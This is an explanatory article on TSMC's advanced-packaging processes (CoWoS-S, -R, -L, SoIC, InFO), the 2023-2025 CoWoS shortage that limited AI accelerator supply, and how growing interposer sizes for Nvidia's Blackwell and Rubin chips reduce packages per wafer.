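# TSMC's Advanced-Packaging Expansion in 2026 and the Bottleneck in AI Chips

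## How an AI accelerator is packaged

Advanced packaging joins several chips so closely, with such fine wiring, that they work almost as one. The most capable AI accelerators (the processors companies use to train and run AI models) cannot be built without it. In April 2026 Taiwan's Central News Agency (CNA) reported that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processor chips, planned to equip seven plants in Taiwan for advanced packaging and convert some older factories to the same work. Wccftech and TrendForce's *TSMC Advances Panel-Level Packaging, CoPoS Pilot Line Reportedly Set for June Completion* (2026) relayed the news in English. The research group Epoch AI found that in 2025 the chip designers Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's capacity in CoWoS, TSMC's main packaging process for AI accelerators.

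### Wafers, dies and the reticle

A chip starts as a small patch on a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. Modern chip factories, or fabs, use 300-millimetre (12-inch) wafers, while older ones use 200-millimetre (8-inch) wafers. The fab builds many copies of the same circuit on each wafer. It deposits a layer of material, prints a pattern on it with light, etches away the unwanted parts and repeats these steps for the next layer. Machines then cut the wafer into rectangles called dies.

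A process node is one generation of this manufacturing technology, such as TSMC's N5 and N3, the "5-nanometre" and "3-nanometre" families. A smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area, but the numbers are labels, and no part of an N3 transistor has to measure three nanometres.

A die has a maximum size, regardless of the node. A lithography machine prints one field of the wafer at a time, and the largest field measures 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, according to Tom's Hardware. Engineers call that area a reticle, after the patterned plate that the light shines through. AI processors are already close to this limit. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell-generation accelerator, contains two dies of about 800 square millimetres each, according to Epoch AI.

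Large dies also waste more of the wafer. A speck of dirt usually ruins one die, whatever its size, so a wafer with a few large dies loses a greater share of them than one with many small dies. The share that works is called the yield. For the B200's dies, Epoch AI assumed a yield of 40% to 70%, most likely 60%, and a price of $17,000 per wafer. Roughly 65 whole dies of that size fit on a 300-millimetre wafer, so at the 60% yield about 39 work and each costs about $440. *CATCH* (Graening, Talukdar and colleagues, 2025), a cost model for such products, cites both the reticle limit and yield as reasons the industry puts several dies into one package when it needs more silicon.

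The front end of chip manufacturing makes circuits on wafers, and the back end packages and tests the finished chips. For decades the back end was the simpler part. A die went into a protective case with metal contacts, and the case went onto a circuit board. An AI accelerator needs much more complex packaging, mainly because of its memory.

### Why the memory sits beside the processor

A large AI model contains far more numbers than a processor die can hold, so the processor has to fetch them repeatedly from separate memory chips, and how fast they arrive often determines how fast the whole calculation runs. In an ordinary server, the memory sits on the circuit board, several centimetres from the processor. In *The Future of Memory*, Dayo, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute the weakness of this arrangement to the limited number of connections. A module of DDR5, the standard server memory,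 has 288 pins, and circuit boards have no practical room for many more. Engineers can run each pin faster, but sending fast signals through long copper tracks uses a lot of energy.

High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, avoids the circuit board. Its makers stack several memory dies on a base die and link them with vertical copper connections that run through the silicon. One stack of HBM3E, a recent generation, has 1,024 pins, and it sits within millimetres of the processor. Dayo and colleagues compared four ways of connecting circuits (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule):

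| Connection | Spacing | Energy per bit | Bandwidth per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring inside one die, 5-nanometre node | 0.028 micrometres | 0.005 picojoules | 131 terabytes a second |
| Hybrid bonding between stacked dies | 9 micrometres | about 0.6 picojoules | 2.5 terabytes a second |
| Microbumps, as used for HBM | 36 micrometres | about 2 picojoules | 1.2 terabytes a second |
| Solder bumps, as used for ordinary memory | 730 micrometres | about 10 picojoules | 0.1 terabytes a second |

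Because the connections cover an area, their density depends on the square of the spacing. About 770 fit into a square millimetre at 36 micrometres apart, but only about two at 730 micrometres. Eight HBM3E stacks at full speed would use roughly 150 watts to send their data through microbumps, and about 770 watts to send the same data at the energy per bit of a circuit-board connection. These figures cover the connection alone. *RPU* (2026) cites 3.44 picojoules per bit for HBM3E as a whole, which also includes reading the memory cells and moving data through the stack.

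An ordinary circuit board also can't space wires closely enough to connect the thousand pins on each HBM stack. *Emulating a large memory with a collection of small ones* (2012) put the closest spacing of wires on a printed circuit board at about 150 micrometres. *Occamy* (2025), which describes a research processor with two HBM stacks, reports wires between processor and memory that are 4.1 micrometres apart and no more than 4.9 millimetres long. Those wires run through an interposer, a thin layer of fine wiring that lies under all the chips in the package and connects them. Most of the work in CoWoS is making the interposer and attaching the chips to it.

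### CoWoS step by step

CoWoS stands for chip on wafer on substrate, which is the order of assembly. TSMC has produced it in volume since 2012. The account below follows *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023), which describes the original version with a silicon interposer, and *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package* (2023), a paper by TSMC engineers Hu, Liang and colleagues.

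TSMC etches deep, narrow holes partway through a blank silicon wafer, lines them with an insulator and a barrier metal, and fills them with copper. These copper columns, called through-silicon vias, carry power up to the chips and signals down from them in the finished package. On top of the columns, TSMC builds several layers of copper wiring using the usual front-end steps of depositing, printing, etching and polishing. It can also embed capacitors, which store small amounts of charge to steady the voltage when the processor's demand jumps. Hu and colleagues cite a 72% smaller initial voltage dip with the first generation of these capacitors. Finally, TSMC plates rows of tiny copper pillars on this side of the wafer and caps them with solder.

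The interposer consists only of wiring and has no transistors. Trade publications have often described it as a product of a 65-nanometre or similarly old process, as AnandTech's *3DFabric* did, but Patel and colleagues reject that label because the interposer is only wiring. Because interposers need no transistors, a company that wants to make them needs moderately precise wafer-processing equipment, but not the machines that make advanced transistors.

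The chip-on-wafer stage comes next. While the interposer wafer is still whole, a machine turns each processor die and HBM stack face down and sets it on its pillars, beside its neighbours. An oven melts the solder, which hardens as it cools into joints called microbumps. Hu and colleagues give their spacing as 30 to 60 micrometres.

Only dies that have passed a test go onto the wafer. The trade calls them known good dies, and the memory maker SK hynix calls the HBM equivalent a "known good stacked die". The tests have to be strict because a package combines many parts. If a package holds two processor dies and eight memory stacks, and each has a 99% chance of being sound, about one package in ten would contain a defective part.

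Resin then flows into the narrow gaps under the dies, and a second pass through the oven cures it. This underfill protects the microbumps from mechanical stress. More resin goes over and around the dies, and a polishing machine removes the excess to leave a flat surface.

TSMC then turns the wafer over and grinds the back of the interposer down to about 100 micrometres, roughly an eighth of a wafer's usual thickness, to expose the ends of the copper columns. The chips and resin on the other side may be stiff enough to support the thinned interposer on their own. TSMC adds larger solder bumps, called C4 bumps, to the exposed columns and saws the wafer into separate modules.

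The last stage puts each module on a substrate, a small multilayer board that spreads the connections far enough apart for an ordinary circuit board. Hu and colleagues built a test package with a 43 by 58 millimetre interposer on a 70 by 76 millimetre substrate. A metal ring or lid completes the package, which then undergoes electrical testing.

If it fails, almost everything in it is lost. The resin and solder hold the parts together permanently, and Epoch AI's cost estimate treats the processor dies and the HBM of a failed package as beyond recovery. Graening and colleagues put the effect into a formula. In simplified form:

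cost of a good package = (dies + memory + interposer + assembly + testing) ÷ share of packages that pass

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that the chip's two processor dies cost about $900 and the packaging itself about $1,100. Failed packages add about $1,000 to the cost of each good one. This estimate ranges from $420 to $1,700 because nobody outside the companies knew the packaging yield, so Epoch AI assumed a yield between 65% and 95%.

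TSMC's newer figures are much better. *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (Chang and Chao, 2026) reports a company vice president's statement that yields on TSMC's largest CoWoS package, which is bigger than the B200's, had passed 98%. With memory at about $2,900 and processor dies at $900, a yield of 80% wastes about $950 of parts for every good package, while a yield of 98% wastes under $80. In a shortage, the lost parts matter more than the lost money, because each failure destroys processor dies and memory stacks that another accelerator could have used. A higher packaging yield therefore also allows more accelerators to be made from the same supply of parts.

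### Three kinds of interposer

TSMC sells CoWoS in three variants, and the letter at the end of each name tells what the interposer consists of.

CoWoS-S uses an interposer made from a single piece of silicon, as in the steps above. TSMC's *CoWoS* page gives its maximum size as 3.3 reticles, or about 2,700 square millimetres. (This area reflects TSMC's engineers' figure of about 830 square millimetres per reticle, slightly less than the full 858.) An interposer larger than one reticle needs several exposures, and the wires must line up exactly where the exposed fields join. According to Hu and colleagues, TSMC reached about 2,500 square millimetres by stitching four fields together. Beyond four, the extra exposures slow production and errors at the seams become hard to control. A larger piece of silicon is also more likely to contain a defect, and fewer pieces fit on each wafer.

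CoWoS-R replaces the silicon interposer with one made of polymer and copper layers, called redistribution layers. Its finest wires are two micrometres wide and two micrometres apart, which is coarser than silicon allows, but the material bends a little. Silicon and the substrate expand by different amounts when they heat up, and the softer interposer absorbs some of the strain that would otherwise fall on the solder joints. TSMC has made this type in volume since 2023.

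CoWoS-L combines the two. TSMC sets small silicon chips, called local silicon interconnects, only where neighbouring dies need very dense wiring between them, and fills the rest of the interposer with moulding resin and coarser copper. To make one, it builds copper posts on a temporary carrier wafer, places tested interconnect chips among them, pours resin into the gaps and polishes the surface flat. A wiring layer goes on top, and the processors and memory follow. The small silicon pieces hold copper lines as fine as 0.8 micrometres, and because each piece is small, most come out without defects and none needs stitching. Hu and colleagues used more than ten of them in a test package with three processor dies and eight HBM stacks. (Intel's competing process, EMIB, also relies on small silicon bridges but sets them into the substrate.)

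CoWoS-L is now the important variant for AI. TSMC began volume production of a 3.5-reticle version in 2024, and Nvidia uses CoWoS-L for the B200. TSMC wrote in its annual report for 2024 that its development work had shifted to this variant. It began mass production of a 5.5-reticle version in 2026 and plans larger ones, along with a successor called CoPoS that uses a square panel instead of a round wafer.

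### Stacked chips and phone chips

SoIC (system on integrated chips) stacks dies directly on top of one another, while CoWoS places them side by side. The dies can be joined without solder through hybrid bonding (see the table above), in which copper pads on the two faces bond to each other. These connections are about nine micrometres apart and use less than a third of the energy per bit of microbumps. AMD is a main customer for SoIC. TSMC classes SoIC as a front-end technology, and a finished stack can go into a CoWoS package much as a single die would, so the two processes are often used together. Nvidia plans to use 3D stacking for its Feynman generation of processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*.

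InFO, or integrated fan-out, is a thinner and simpler package that TSMC uses mainly for phone processors. It has no separate interposer. TSMC had not published the process when Semiconductor Digest's *Insights From Leading Edge* (2016) pieced it together from industry reports. In that account, the dies, with copper pillars already on them, go face up on tape, resin surrounds them to form a new artificial wafer, and the wiring is built directly on its polished surface. Apple's A10 processor came in this package that year. WMCM, the wafer-level multi-chip module, is a newer relative that combines several chips, and CNA's report says it is also for Apple's high-end processors. Both processes affect the supply of AI chips because they can share a building with CoWoS. When TSMC (2023) opened its packaging plant in Zhunan, it said it could shift capacity there among SoIC, InFO and CoWoS, so a plant's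 total output is a poor guide to how many accelerators it packages.

### How a packaging line differs from a fab

Part of CoWoS is wafer work, and a packaging plant has its own lithography machines, but they are far less precise than those in a leading-edge fab. The *TWINSCAN XT:260*, which the Dutch equipment maker ASML designed for packaging and similar work, prints details as small as 400 nanometres using light from a mercury lamp. Techzine's *First ASML scanner for advanced packaging delivered* reported that ASML had delivered the first one by the time of its third-quarter results in 2025. By contrast, the wires inside a die made on a 5-nanometre process can sit 28 nanometres apart, according to Dayo and colleagues. Leading-edge fabs print their finest layers with extreme ultraviolet light, which needs much more expensive machines.

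The packaging machine accepts wafers up to 1.7 millimetres thick, more than twice the usual 0.775, and Tom's Hardware reports that they can be warped by as much as a millimetre. It processes up to 270 wafers an hour. Packaging also uses machines for placing dies, dispensing resin, moulding and grinding. These have little counterpart in the front end, where a modern fab takes a wafer through about 5,000 steps.

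A packaging plant costs much less than a wafer fab. In 2023 TSMC planned to spend nearly $2.9 billion on a packaging plant at Tongluo, about what a wafer fab had cost a decade earlier, as AnandTech's *TSMC to Build $2.87 Billion Facility For Advanced Chip Packaging* pointed out. TSMC's first three fabs in Arizona cost $65 billion, according to Focus Taiwan, or nearly $22 billion each. American building costs inflate that figure, but fabs in Taiwan are also expensive. TweakTown's *TSMC begins work on 'world's most advanced' chip fab* cites a price of $48.5 billion for a new site in Taichung, where TSMC plans at least four phases. Even if that sum covers all four, each costs about four times as much as the Tongluo plant. CNA expected TSMC to spend 70% to 80% of its $52 billion to $56 billion investment budget for 2026 on advanced process nodes, and 10% to 20% on packaging, testing, mask-making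 and related work combined.

A packaging plant also takes less time than a fab, though how much less depends on the schedule used. In the transcript of TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the chief executive, C.C. Wei, says that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up, or three to five years in all. TrendForce's *TSMC Plans Rapid CoWoS Expansion Through 2026 in Response to Client Demand* (2024) reports that Jun He, the vice president in charge of packaging, said TSMC had cut the construction time for packaging plants from between three and five years to under two, and sometimes to a year and a half. A year later, according to TrendForce, he said that some lines had to reach full output within a year, or even three quarters. Those figures add up to between two and a quarter and three years, but they come from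 a period when TSMC was rushing to expand and customers were complaining. The Zhunan plant, which TSMC started work on in 2020, before the rush for AI chips, did not open until June 2023.

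## The 2023 shortage: chips available, packaging short

The Zhunan plant opened on 8 June 2023. That week, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, confirmed at a shareholder meeting that demand for advanced packaging had outgrown the company's capacity, as TechNode's *TSMC accelerates investment in advanced packaging to meet surging demand* (2023) reported. For most of its eleven years, CoWoS had served a small market of expensive products, such as Xilinx's programmable chips and Nvidia's data-centre processors. Within months of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, cloud companies and AI developers wanted more accelerators than Nvidia and its rivals could deliver.

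### Packaging runs short in a weak year

The rush for AI chips came during a slump in almost everything else TSMC made. In the first quarter of 2023, its dollar revenue fell 16.1% from the previous quarter as customers cut orders to work through unsold stock (*Q1 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2023). On that call, C.C. Wei, the chief executive, mentioned AI only as a recent "incremental upside". Three months later, TSMC expected its full-year revenue to drop by about 10%, and Wei agreed when an analyst asked whether almost every application other than AI would be weak in the second half.

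That exchange comes from TSMC's *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), in which a JPMorgan analyst also asked when the supply of AI accelerators would catch up with demand. "For the front-end part, we don't have any problem to support," Wei said. He said the problem was in the back end, especially CoWoS, where TSMC found it very hard to meet all of its customers' demand. Wei expected some relief towards the end of 2024. Asked for a number, he said TSMC would add roughly "2x" of capacity. In a later correction to the transcript, the company said CoWoS capacity would double in 2024 compared with 2023.

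At the SEMICON Taiwan trade show in September, Liu said the shortage was in CoWoS capacity. "It's not the shortage of AI chips," he told Nikkei Asia, in remarks relayed by T0@st in *TSMC Prediction*. TSMC could not meet all its customers' needs but was trying to support about 80% of them. According to TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023), Liu blamed a sudden threefold increase in demand for CoWoS. TSMC expected capacity to catch up in a year and a half, which meant early 2025.

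A press estimate from the following week is close to Liu's figure. TrendForce's *Facing CoWoS Shortage, TSMC’s Taichung Plant Joins Capacity Support* (2023) cites Taiwan's Commercial Times, whose industry sources put CoWoS capacity at 150,000 to 300,000 "units" a year, more than 20% short of demand. The units are probably wafers, since the lower end matches other estimates of TSMC's wafer capacity at the time. The 20% figure may have come from Liu, so it adds little independent evidence.

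TSMC's front end had spare capacity in 2023, but not at every node. The company shipped the equivalent of 12.0 million 12-inch wafers that year, down 21% from 15.3 million in 2022, according to TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2024). That total covers every process node, and some of the idle lines could not have made an AI accelerator. The 7-nanometre lines were underused because annual smartphone sales had dropped from about 1.4 billion to 1.1 billion and a major customer had delayed a product, as Wei explained in October. Demand for the newest node, N3, exceeded what TSMC could supply in April.

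In April 2024 Wei agreed with an analyst that most AI accelerators were still on 5- or 4-nanometre processes (TSMC, 2024). The lines for these processes, the N5 family, were busier than the older ones, and their revenue rose strongly in the third quarter of 2023. But on the same call TSMC confirmed that it was using some N5 tools to make N3 wafers instead. It would hardly have done that if its AI customers had been waiting for N5 wafers.

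### How many wafers a million H100s need

Nvidia's H100, its main AI accelerator in 2023, shows why packaging ran short first. The package contains one 814-square-millimetre processor die, which TSMC makes on an N5-family process. The die has six sites for HBM stacks beside it, three on each side, and five hold working memory, 80 gigabytes in all. The package uses a silicon interposer (CoWoS-S). All the results below are estimates because TSMC and Nvidia do not publish yields or packaging capacity.

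The die is about the same size as each B200 die, so the same front-end figures apply. A wafer holds 65 dies, and 39 of them work at a 60% yield. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts yields at advanced nodes at 50% to 85%, with lower yields for larger dies.

The interposer also has to hold the memory, and Epoch AI allows 11 by 11 millimetres for each HBM stack. With three stacks on either side of the die and small gaps between them, the interposer measures about 50 by 35 millimetres, or roughly two reticles. About 28 interposers fit on a wafer if its outer three millimetres go unused. Epoch AI puts the yield of CoWoS-S at 95% to 99%. At 97%, a CoWoS wafer gives 27 good packages, and a front-end wafer supplies about 38 finished H100s after packaging losses.

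Epoch AI estimates TSMC's front-end output by dividing the company's revenue from each node by an estimated price per wafer. That gives 347,000 N5-family wafers in the first quarter of 2024, or about 116,000 a month. For CoWoS capacity, it relies on industry reports of 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023.

| | Processor wafers (N5 family) | CoWoS wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Dies or packages that fit on a wafer | 65 | 28 |
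| Finished H100s per wafer | 38 | 27 |
| Wafers for a million H100s | 26,400 | 36,800 |
| TSMC's monthly output or capacity | 116,000 | 13,000 to 16,000 |
| Time to supply a million H100s | 1 week | 10 to 12 weeks |

If TSMC had used all its CoWoS lines for the H100, it could have packaged about 390,000 a month, and their processors would have taken only about 9% of its N5-family wafers. Die yield is the least certain assumption, but it has little effect on this result. Across Epoch AI's full range of yields, a million H100s need between 19,000 and 32,000 processor wafers, and even the higher number is little more than a week's output. The interposer's larger size explains only a small part of the gap between chip supply and packaging capacity. Most of the gap exists because TSMC's monthly output of N5-family wafers was about eight times its CoWoS wafer capacity.

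Phones, PCs and networking equipment used most of the advanced processor wafers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) calls advanced logic a "softer" constraint because AI chip designers could outbid those other buyers. CoWoS offered much less room for this because AI chips already used most of the capacity, so a higher bid usually took packaging from another AI chip.

Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 fit the H100 calculation. In those estimates, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used about 7% of advanced logic wafers, while Nvidia alone used 53% of CoWoS capacity. The explorer's announcement puts the logic share at about 11%, which is still small. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers that year, close to JPMorgan's figure of 192,000.

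### Why TSMC had not built ahead

In mid-2023, processors for AI servers brought in only about 6% of TSMC's revenue. On the July call, Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan said packaging's gross margin had been below the company's average, and asked whether TSMC would now raise prices. Wei did not dispute the point about margins, and answered that customers cared most about an assured supply and that TSMC would "sell our value", its usual phrase for charging more.

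In April 2023 the company was also tightening its budget where it could. It planned to invest $32 billion to $36 billion that year, and by July it expected to finish near the bottom of that range. On the April call, Wendell Huang, the finance chief, named leading-edge and specialty technologies as the areas for investment. On the July call he added advanced packaging.

TSMC had recently built capacity for demand that did not arrive, and it could not be sure that AI would be different. Wei said in October that the company had expected its 7-nanometre lines to be full in 2023, but that phone sales had then collapsed. In July Chan asked Liu how TSMC could tell whether the AI orders were real, given that customers were in an "arms race" to book capacity. Liu replied that one could not extrapolate the "short-term frenzy", and that TSMC could not predict whether the sudden demand would continue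 or flatten out the following year. For its long-term forecast, TSMC assumed that a certain share of data-centre processors would be AI processors, but it had yet to check this assumption against real data.

TSMC's 2023 forecast for server AI processors turned out far too low. In July 2023 the company expected them to grow by close to 50% a year and reach a low-teens percentage of its revenue in five years. By April 2024 it expected them to reach that share in 2024, and more than 20% by 2028. Even if TSMC had built enough CoWoS capacity to meet its 2023 forecast, it would still have run short.

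Once TSMC decided to expand, it had to wait for equipment. In October 2023, Wei said TSMC was trying to more than double its CoWoS capacity but was "limited by my supplier's capability or their capacity", according to TrendForce's *TSMC Q323 Earnings Call Full Transcript* (2023). Floor space was probably less of a problem. The cleanroom at Zhunan was larger than those of all TSMC's other packaging plants combined. TSMC expected the site to process the equivalent of more than a million wafers a year across all its packaging and stacking work, while CoWoS capacity at the end of 2023 was less than 200,000 wafers a year.

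### Capacity doubles and the shortage continues

TSMC beat its target. Industry estimates collected by Epoch AI put CoWoS capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, two to three times the level of a year earlier. But the expected end of the shortage kept moving back. In January 2024, Wei said TSMC still could not offer enough packaging and that the shortage would continue into the next year, according to Lincoln Daily News' *TSMC bullish on AI demand, forecasts 20% revenue growth this year*. In April, he said capacity would probably more than double in 2024 and TSMC was sending some work to outside contractors, but that this was "still not enough".

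On a July 2024 call, he said he expected supply to stay very tight "all the way through probably 2025" and hoped for relief in 2026, at least a year later than hoped a year earlier (Constellation Research, *TSMC's Q2*). SiliconANGLE (2024) again gives CoWoS as the cause in its report on the same call.

Taiwan's government gave the same explanation. Economy Minister Wang Mei-hua said in March 2024, when she announced new packaging plants in Chiayi, that TSMC had received "massive orders" but that a lack of CoWoS capacity had held back shipments, the Taipei Times reported. Wang had just met a TSMC vice president about the project, so she was probably repeating the company's view rather than giving an independent finding.

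The size of the shortage is uncertain because customers had a reason to ask for more than they needed. When a supplier fills only 80% of each order, a buyer can get closer to what it wants by ordering extra. Chan said on the April 2024 call that TSMC's major customer was reportedly demanding twice as much capacity for the following year. TSMC never published how it separated real need from inflated requests. Liu's 80% is therefore the share of requests TSMC could meet, and it may have met a larger share of the accelerator demand that buyers would actually have paid for.

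### Was memory the tighter limit?

An H100 also needs HBM, which only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make. If they could not supply enough, extra CoWoS capacity would not have led to more accelerators. TSMC does not make HBM and could directly observe only its own production lines, so its executives could in principle have missed a memory shortage. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* lists memory, packaging and advanced logic as all in tight supply since 2023.

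A million H100s contain 80 million gigabytes of HBM. At about $15 per gigabyte, the price implied by Epoch AI's cost estimate for the B200, that memory would cost $1.2 billion, or slightly more with losses in packaging. Epoch AI estimates worldwide HBM sales in the first quarter of 2024 at $2.5 billion. By this rough comparison, the memory makers needed about six weeks to supply a million H100s, compared with ten to twelve weeks for CoWoS and one week for the processors.

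Memory comes second in that comparison, but the ranking is uncertain because the $2.5 billion in sales includes older generations that cannot replace the HBM3 used in the H100. If HBM3 made up only half of those sales, memory for a million H100s would have taken about thirteen weeks, slightly longer than packaging.

Epoch AI's estimates of 2024 purchases are stronger evidence that packaging was the tighter limit. The four big American designers used 64% to 68% of the world's HBM by value throughout the year, and 98% of CoWoS capacity in the fourth quarter. If memory had been the tighter limit, one would expect the designers to have bought nearly all the HBM and some CoWoS lines to have stood idle for lack of it.

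Much of the remaining memory went to China. Samsung shipped an estimated seven million HBM stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024 alone, as buyers stocked up before new American export controls took effect. Epoch AI assumes that these were mostly HBM2E, an older generation, and values them at $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion. Nvidia could not have put them in an H100, so they were not really spare supply. The 98% for CoWoS is also approximate, because Epoch AI draws a straight line between year-end capacity estimates. Its series starts in January 2024, so the case for packaging in 2023 rests on TSMC's statements and on rough calculations like the one above, although Liu and Wei had little to gain from blaming their own company for a shortage if the memory makers had caused it.

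In 2025, HBM replaced packaging as the tighter limit. TSMC's expansion cut the four designers' share of CoWoS capacity from 99% in the first quarter to between 83% and 86% for the rest of the year, while their share of HBM rose to 92% in the third quarter and 97% in the fourth. Export controls had cut off most Chinese buyers by then, but accelerators were also using more memory. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, more than three and a half times as much as the H100.

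## Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin: why packages keep growing

The B300 has more memory than the H100 because its HBM stacks are larger and it has eight of them instead of five. Every added memory stack or processor die needs room on the interposer. A larger interposer means fewer packages from each CoWoS wafer, so accelerator output grows more slowly than packaging capacity measured in wafers.

### From Hopper to Rubin

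TSMC's interposers were growing well before the AI boom. The timeline on TSMC's CoWoS page lists two chips from 2019: a graphics processor with four HBM stacks on a one-reticle interposer, and an AI accelerator on a 1.5-reticle interposer. TSMC and Broadcom announced a two-reticle interposer in 2020. The H100, from Nvidia's Hopper generation, needs an interposer of only about two reticles, well within the range of CoWoS-S.

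Blackwell, the next generation, reached the end of that range. If each HBM stack takes up the area Epoch AI allows for it, the B200's two dies and eight stacks alone cover about 2,570 square millimetres, or 95% of the largest silicon interposer TSMC offers. The other 5% would have to hold all the gaps between the chips and the margin around them.

TSMC recommends CoWoS-L or CoWoS-R above 3.3 reticles. CoWoS-R's polymer interposer was probably unsuitable for the B200, because Nvidia runs the chip's two dies as one processor, and the link of 10 terabytes a second between them needs very dense wiring. CoWoS-L provides that wiring through silicon bridges where the dies meet. The B200 almost certainly uses the 3.5-reticle version of CoWoS-L, which was new in 2024, when Nvidia launched Blackwell. That size was still TSMC's largest in May 2025, according to TrendForce's *Wafer-Level Packaging Showdown*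 (2025).

Rubin is Nvidia's chip generation for 2026. In April, TrendForce relayed a Commercial Times report that Rubin had reached 5.5 reticles, which is also the size of the largest package TSMC began mass-producing in 2026. Nvidia has not published a figure, and this one seems high. Like the B200, Rubin has two large processor dies and eight memory stacks, which would cover a little over three reticles by the same allowances. The newer HBM4 stacks may be wider, and smaller dies also take up some room, but these probably don't account for the difference. Commercial Times may have given the maximum size TSMC's process allows instead of Rubin's actual size.

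TSMC plans a 9.5-reticle package with up to 12 HBM stacks for 2027, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Cutting-Edge SoW-X Packaging Set for Mass Production by 2027*. A 14-reticle package with 20 stacks should follow in 2028 and a larger one with 24 stacks in 2029, Chang and Chao reported from TSMC's technology symposium. Fourteen reticles cover about 12,000 square millimetres, enough for around ten of the largest possible processor dies and the 20 stacks.

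TSMC is also developing packages the size of a whole wafer, so each wafer would yield only one. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president, said such a package could join 58 reticle-sized dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says panel packaging won't replace CoWoS anytime soon* (2026).

### How many packages fit on a wafer

An interposer of 5.5 reticles has an area of about 4,720 square millimetres, equal to a square about 69 millimetres on a side. Nine such squares in a three-by-three block measure just over 291 millimetres diagonally. With the same unused edge as in the H100 calculation, the usable part of a wafer is 294 millimetres across, so nine packages barely fit.

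A square interposer of 9.5 reticles is 90 millimetres on a side. A wafer can hold five of them in a cross or four in a two-by-two block, but not nine. The table gives the highest count for each size, assuming that the interposers touch and that a saw separates them with straight cuts across the whole wafer. All the interposers are square except the H100's.

| Interposer | Dimensions | Packages per wafer | Wafer area used |
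|---|---|---|---|
| H100, about 2 reticles | 50 × 35 mm | 28 | 69% |
| 3.5 reticles (2024) | 55 × 55 mm | 14 | 59% |
| 5.5 reticles (2026) | 69 × 69 mm | 9 | 60% |
| 9.5 reticles (planned for 2027) | 90 × 90 mm | 5 | 58% |
| 14 reticles (planned for 2028) | 110 × 110 mm | 2 | 34% |

Commercial Times reported lower numbers, with seven Rubin-sized packages per wafer and in some cases only four. Spacing can explain the figure of seven. The block of nine leaves less than a millimetre between neighbours, but production needs room for the saw and for a margin of resin around the chips. If each package takes up 72 millimetres per side instead of 69, only seven fit, and the count stays at seven up to 77 millimetres. The interposer's shape also affects the count. A rectangle of 60 by 79 millimetres has the same area as the 69-millimetre square, but a wafer holds at most eight of them.

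The figure of four fits the next package size up, 9.5 reticles. With three millimetres between packages of that size, the cross of five no longer fits, but four packages do. Spacing can't explain the figure for 5.5-reticle packages, because each would need more than 20 millimetres of empty space beside it. Commercial Times was probably describing two generations of package in one sentence.

Because fewer of the larger packages fit on each wafer, TSMC's package output grows more slowly than its wafer capacity. CoWoS capacity in wafers grew about 2.6-fold during 2024, according to industry estimates collected by Epoch AI. If every line had made H100s at the start of that year and B200s at the end, output would have risen only about 30%, from roughly 400,000 packages a month to 525,000.

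The same arithmetic applies to TSMC's plans. The company expects its CoWoS and SoIC capacity to grow by more than 80% a year through 2027, according to Chang and Chao. If all customers moved from 3.5-reticle to 5.5-reticle interposers in one year, 80% more wafers would produce 16% more packages. A move from 5.5 to 9.5 reticles would cancel out the growth. But customers move at different times, and many chips stay on smaller interposers, so the actual effect is weaker.

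Counting packages, by contrast, understates the growth in computing power. A full wafer carries 28 H100 packages with one large processor die each, or 14 B200 packages with two each, so the number of dies is the same. Interposers of 3.5 to 9.5 reticles cover about 60% of the wafer, so the total chip area it can carry hardly changes. Much more of the wafer is wasted at 14 reticles, where only two square packages fit and cover a third of it. Three rectangular packages of about 85 by 141 millimetres would fit, but nearly half the wafer would still go to waste.

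### Why large packages bend

Silicon expands by about three millionths of its length for each degree Celsius of heating, and the plastic-based substrate expands by around five times as much. The solder sets at more than 200 degrees Celsius, joining the parts. As a package with a 90-millimetre interposer cools to room temperature, the silicon would shrink by about 0.05 millimetres if it were free to move, and the same length of substrate would shrink by about 0.27 millimetres. The solder joints absorb part of the difference, and the rest bends the package like the two-metal strip in a thermostat, an effect engineers call warpage.

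For a given thickness and set of materials, the height of the bend increases with the square of the package's length, and so in proportion to its area. A 14-reticle package would bend four times as far as a 3.5-reticle one. Solder bumps near the edge can then lift away from their contacts while others are squashed together, and the joints can crack after many cycles of heating and cooling. Warpage also disrupts manufacturing, because a lithography machine can't focus or align a pattern properly on a curved surface.

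CoWoS-L avoids a huge, brittle sheet of silicon, but it adds a complication because its interposer combines silicon, resin, copper and polymer, which all expand differently when heated.

Nvidia said in its August 2024 results that it had changed Blackwell's mask, the patterned plate used to print the chip's circuits, to improve production yield. It said volume production would begin in the quarter ending in January 2025. In October, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the chip had worked but a design flaw had kept yields low. He said the flaw was entirely Nvidia's fault and denied reports of a quarrel with TSMC.

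Nvidia did not explain the flaw in detail. SemiAnalysis, the research firm Patel founded, attributed it to a mismatch in thermal expansion between the processor dies, the silicon bridges, the rest of the interposer and the substrate, which made packages warp and fail. SemiAnalysis said Nvidia responded by redesigning the die's top metal layers and solder bumps. That fits what Nvidia told investors, because changing the top layers needs only a few new masks and no new circuit design. It would also explain how Nvidia recovered quickly enough to sell $11 billion of Blackwell products in the quarter to January 2025.

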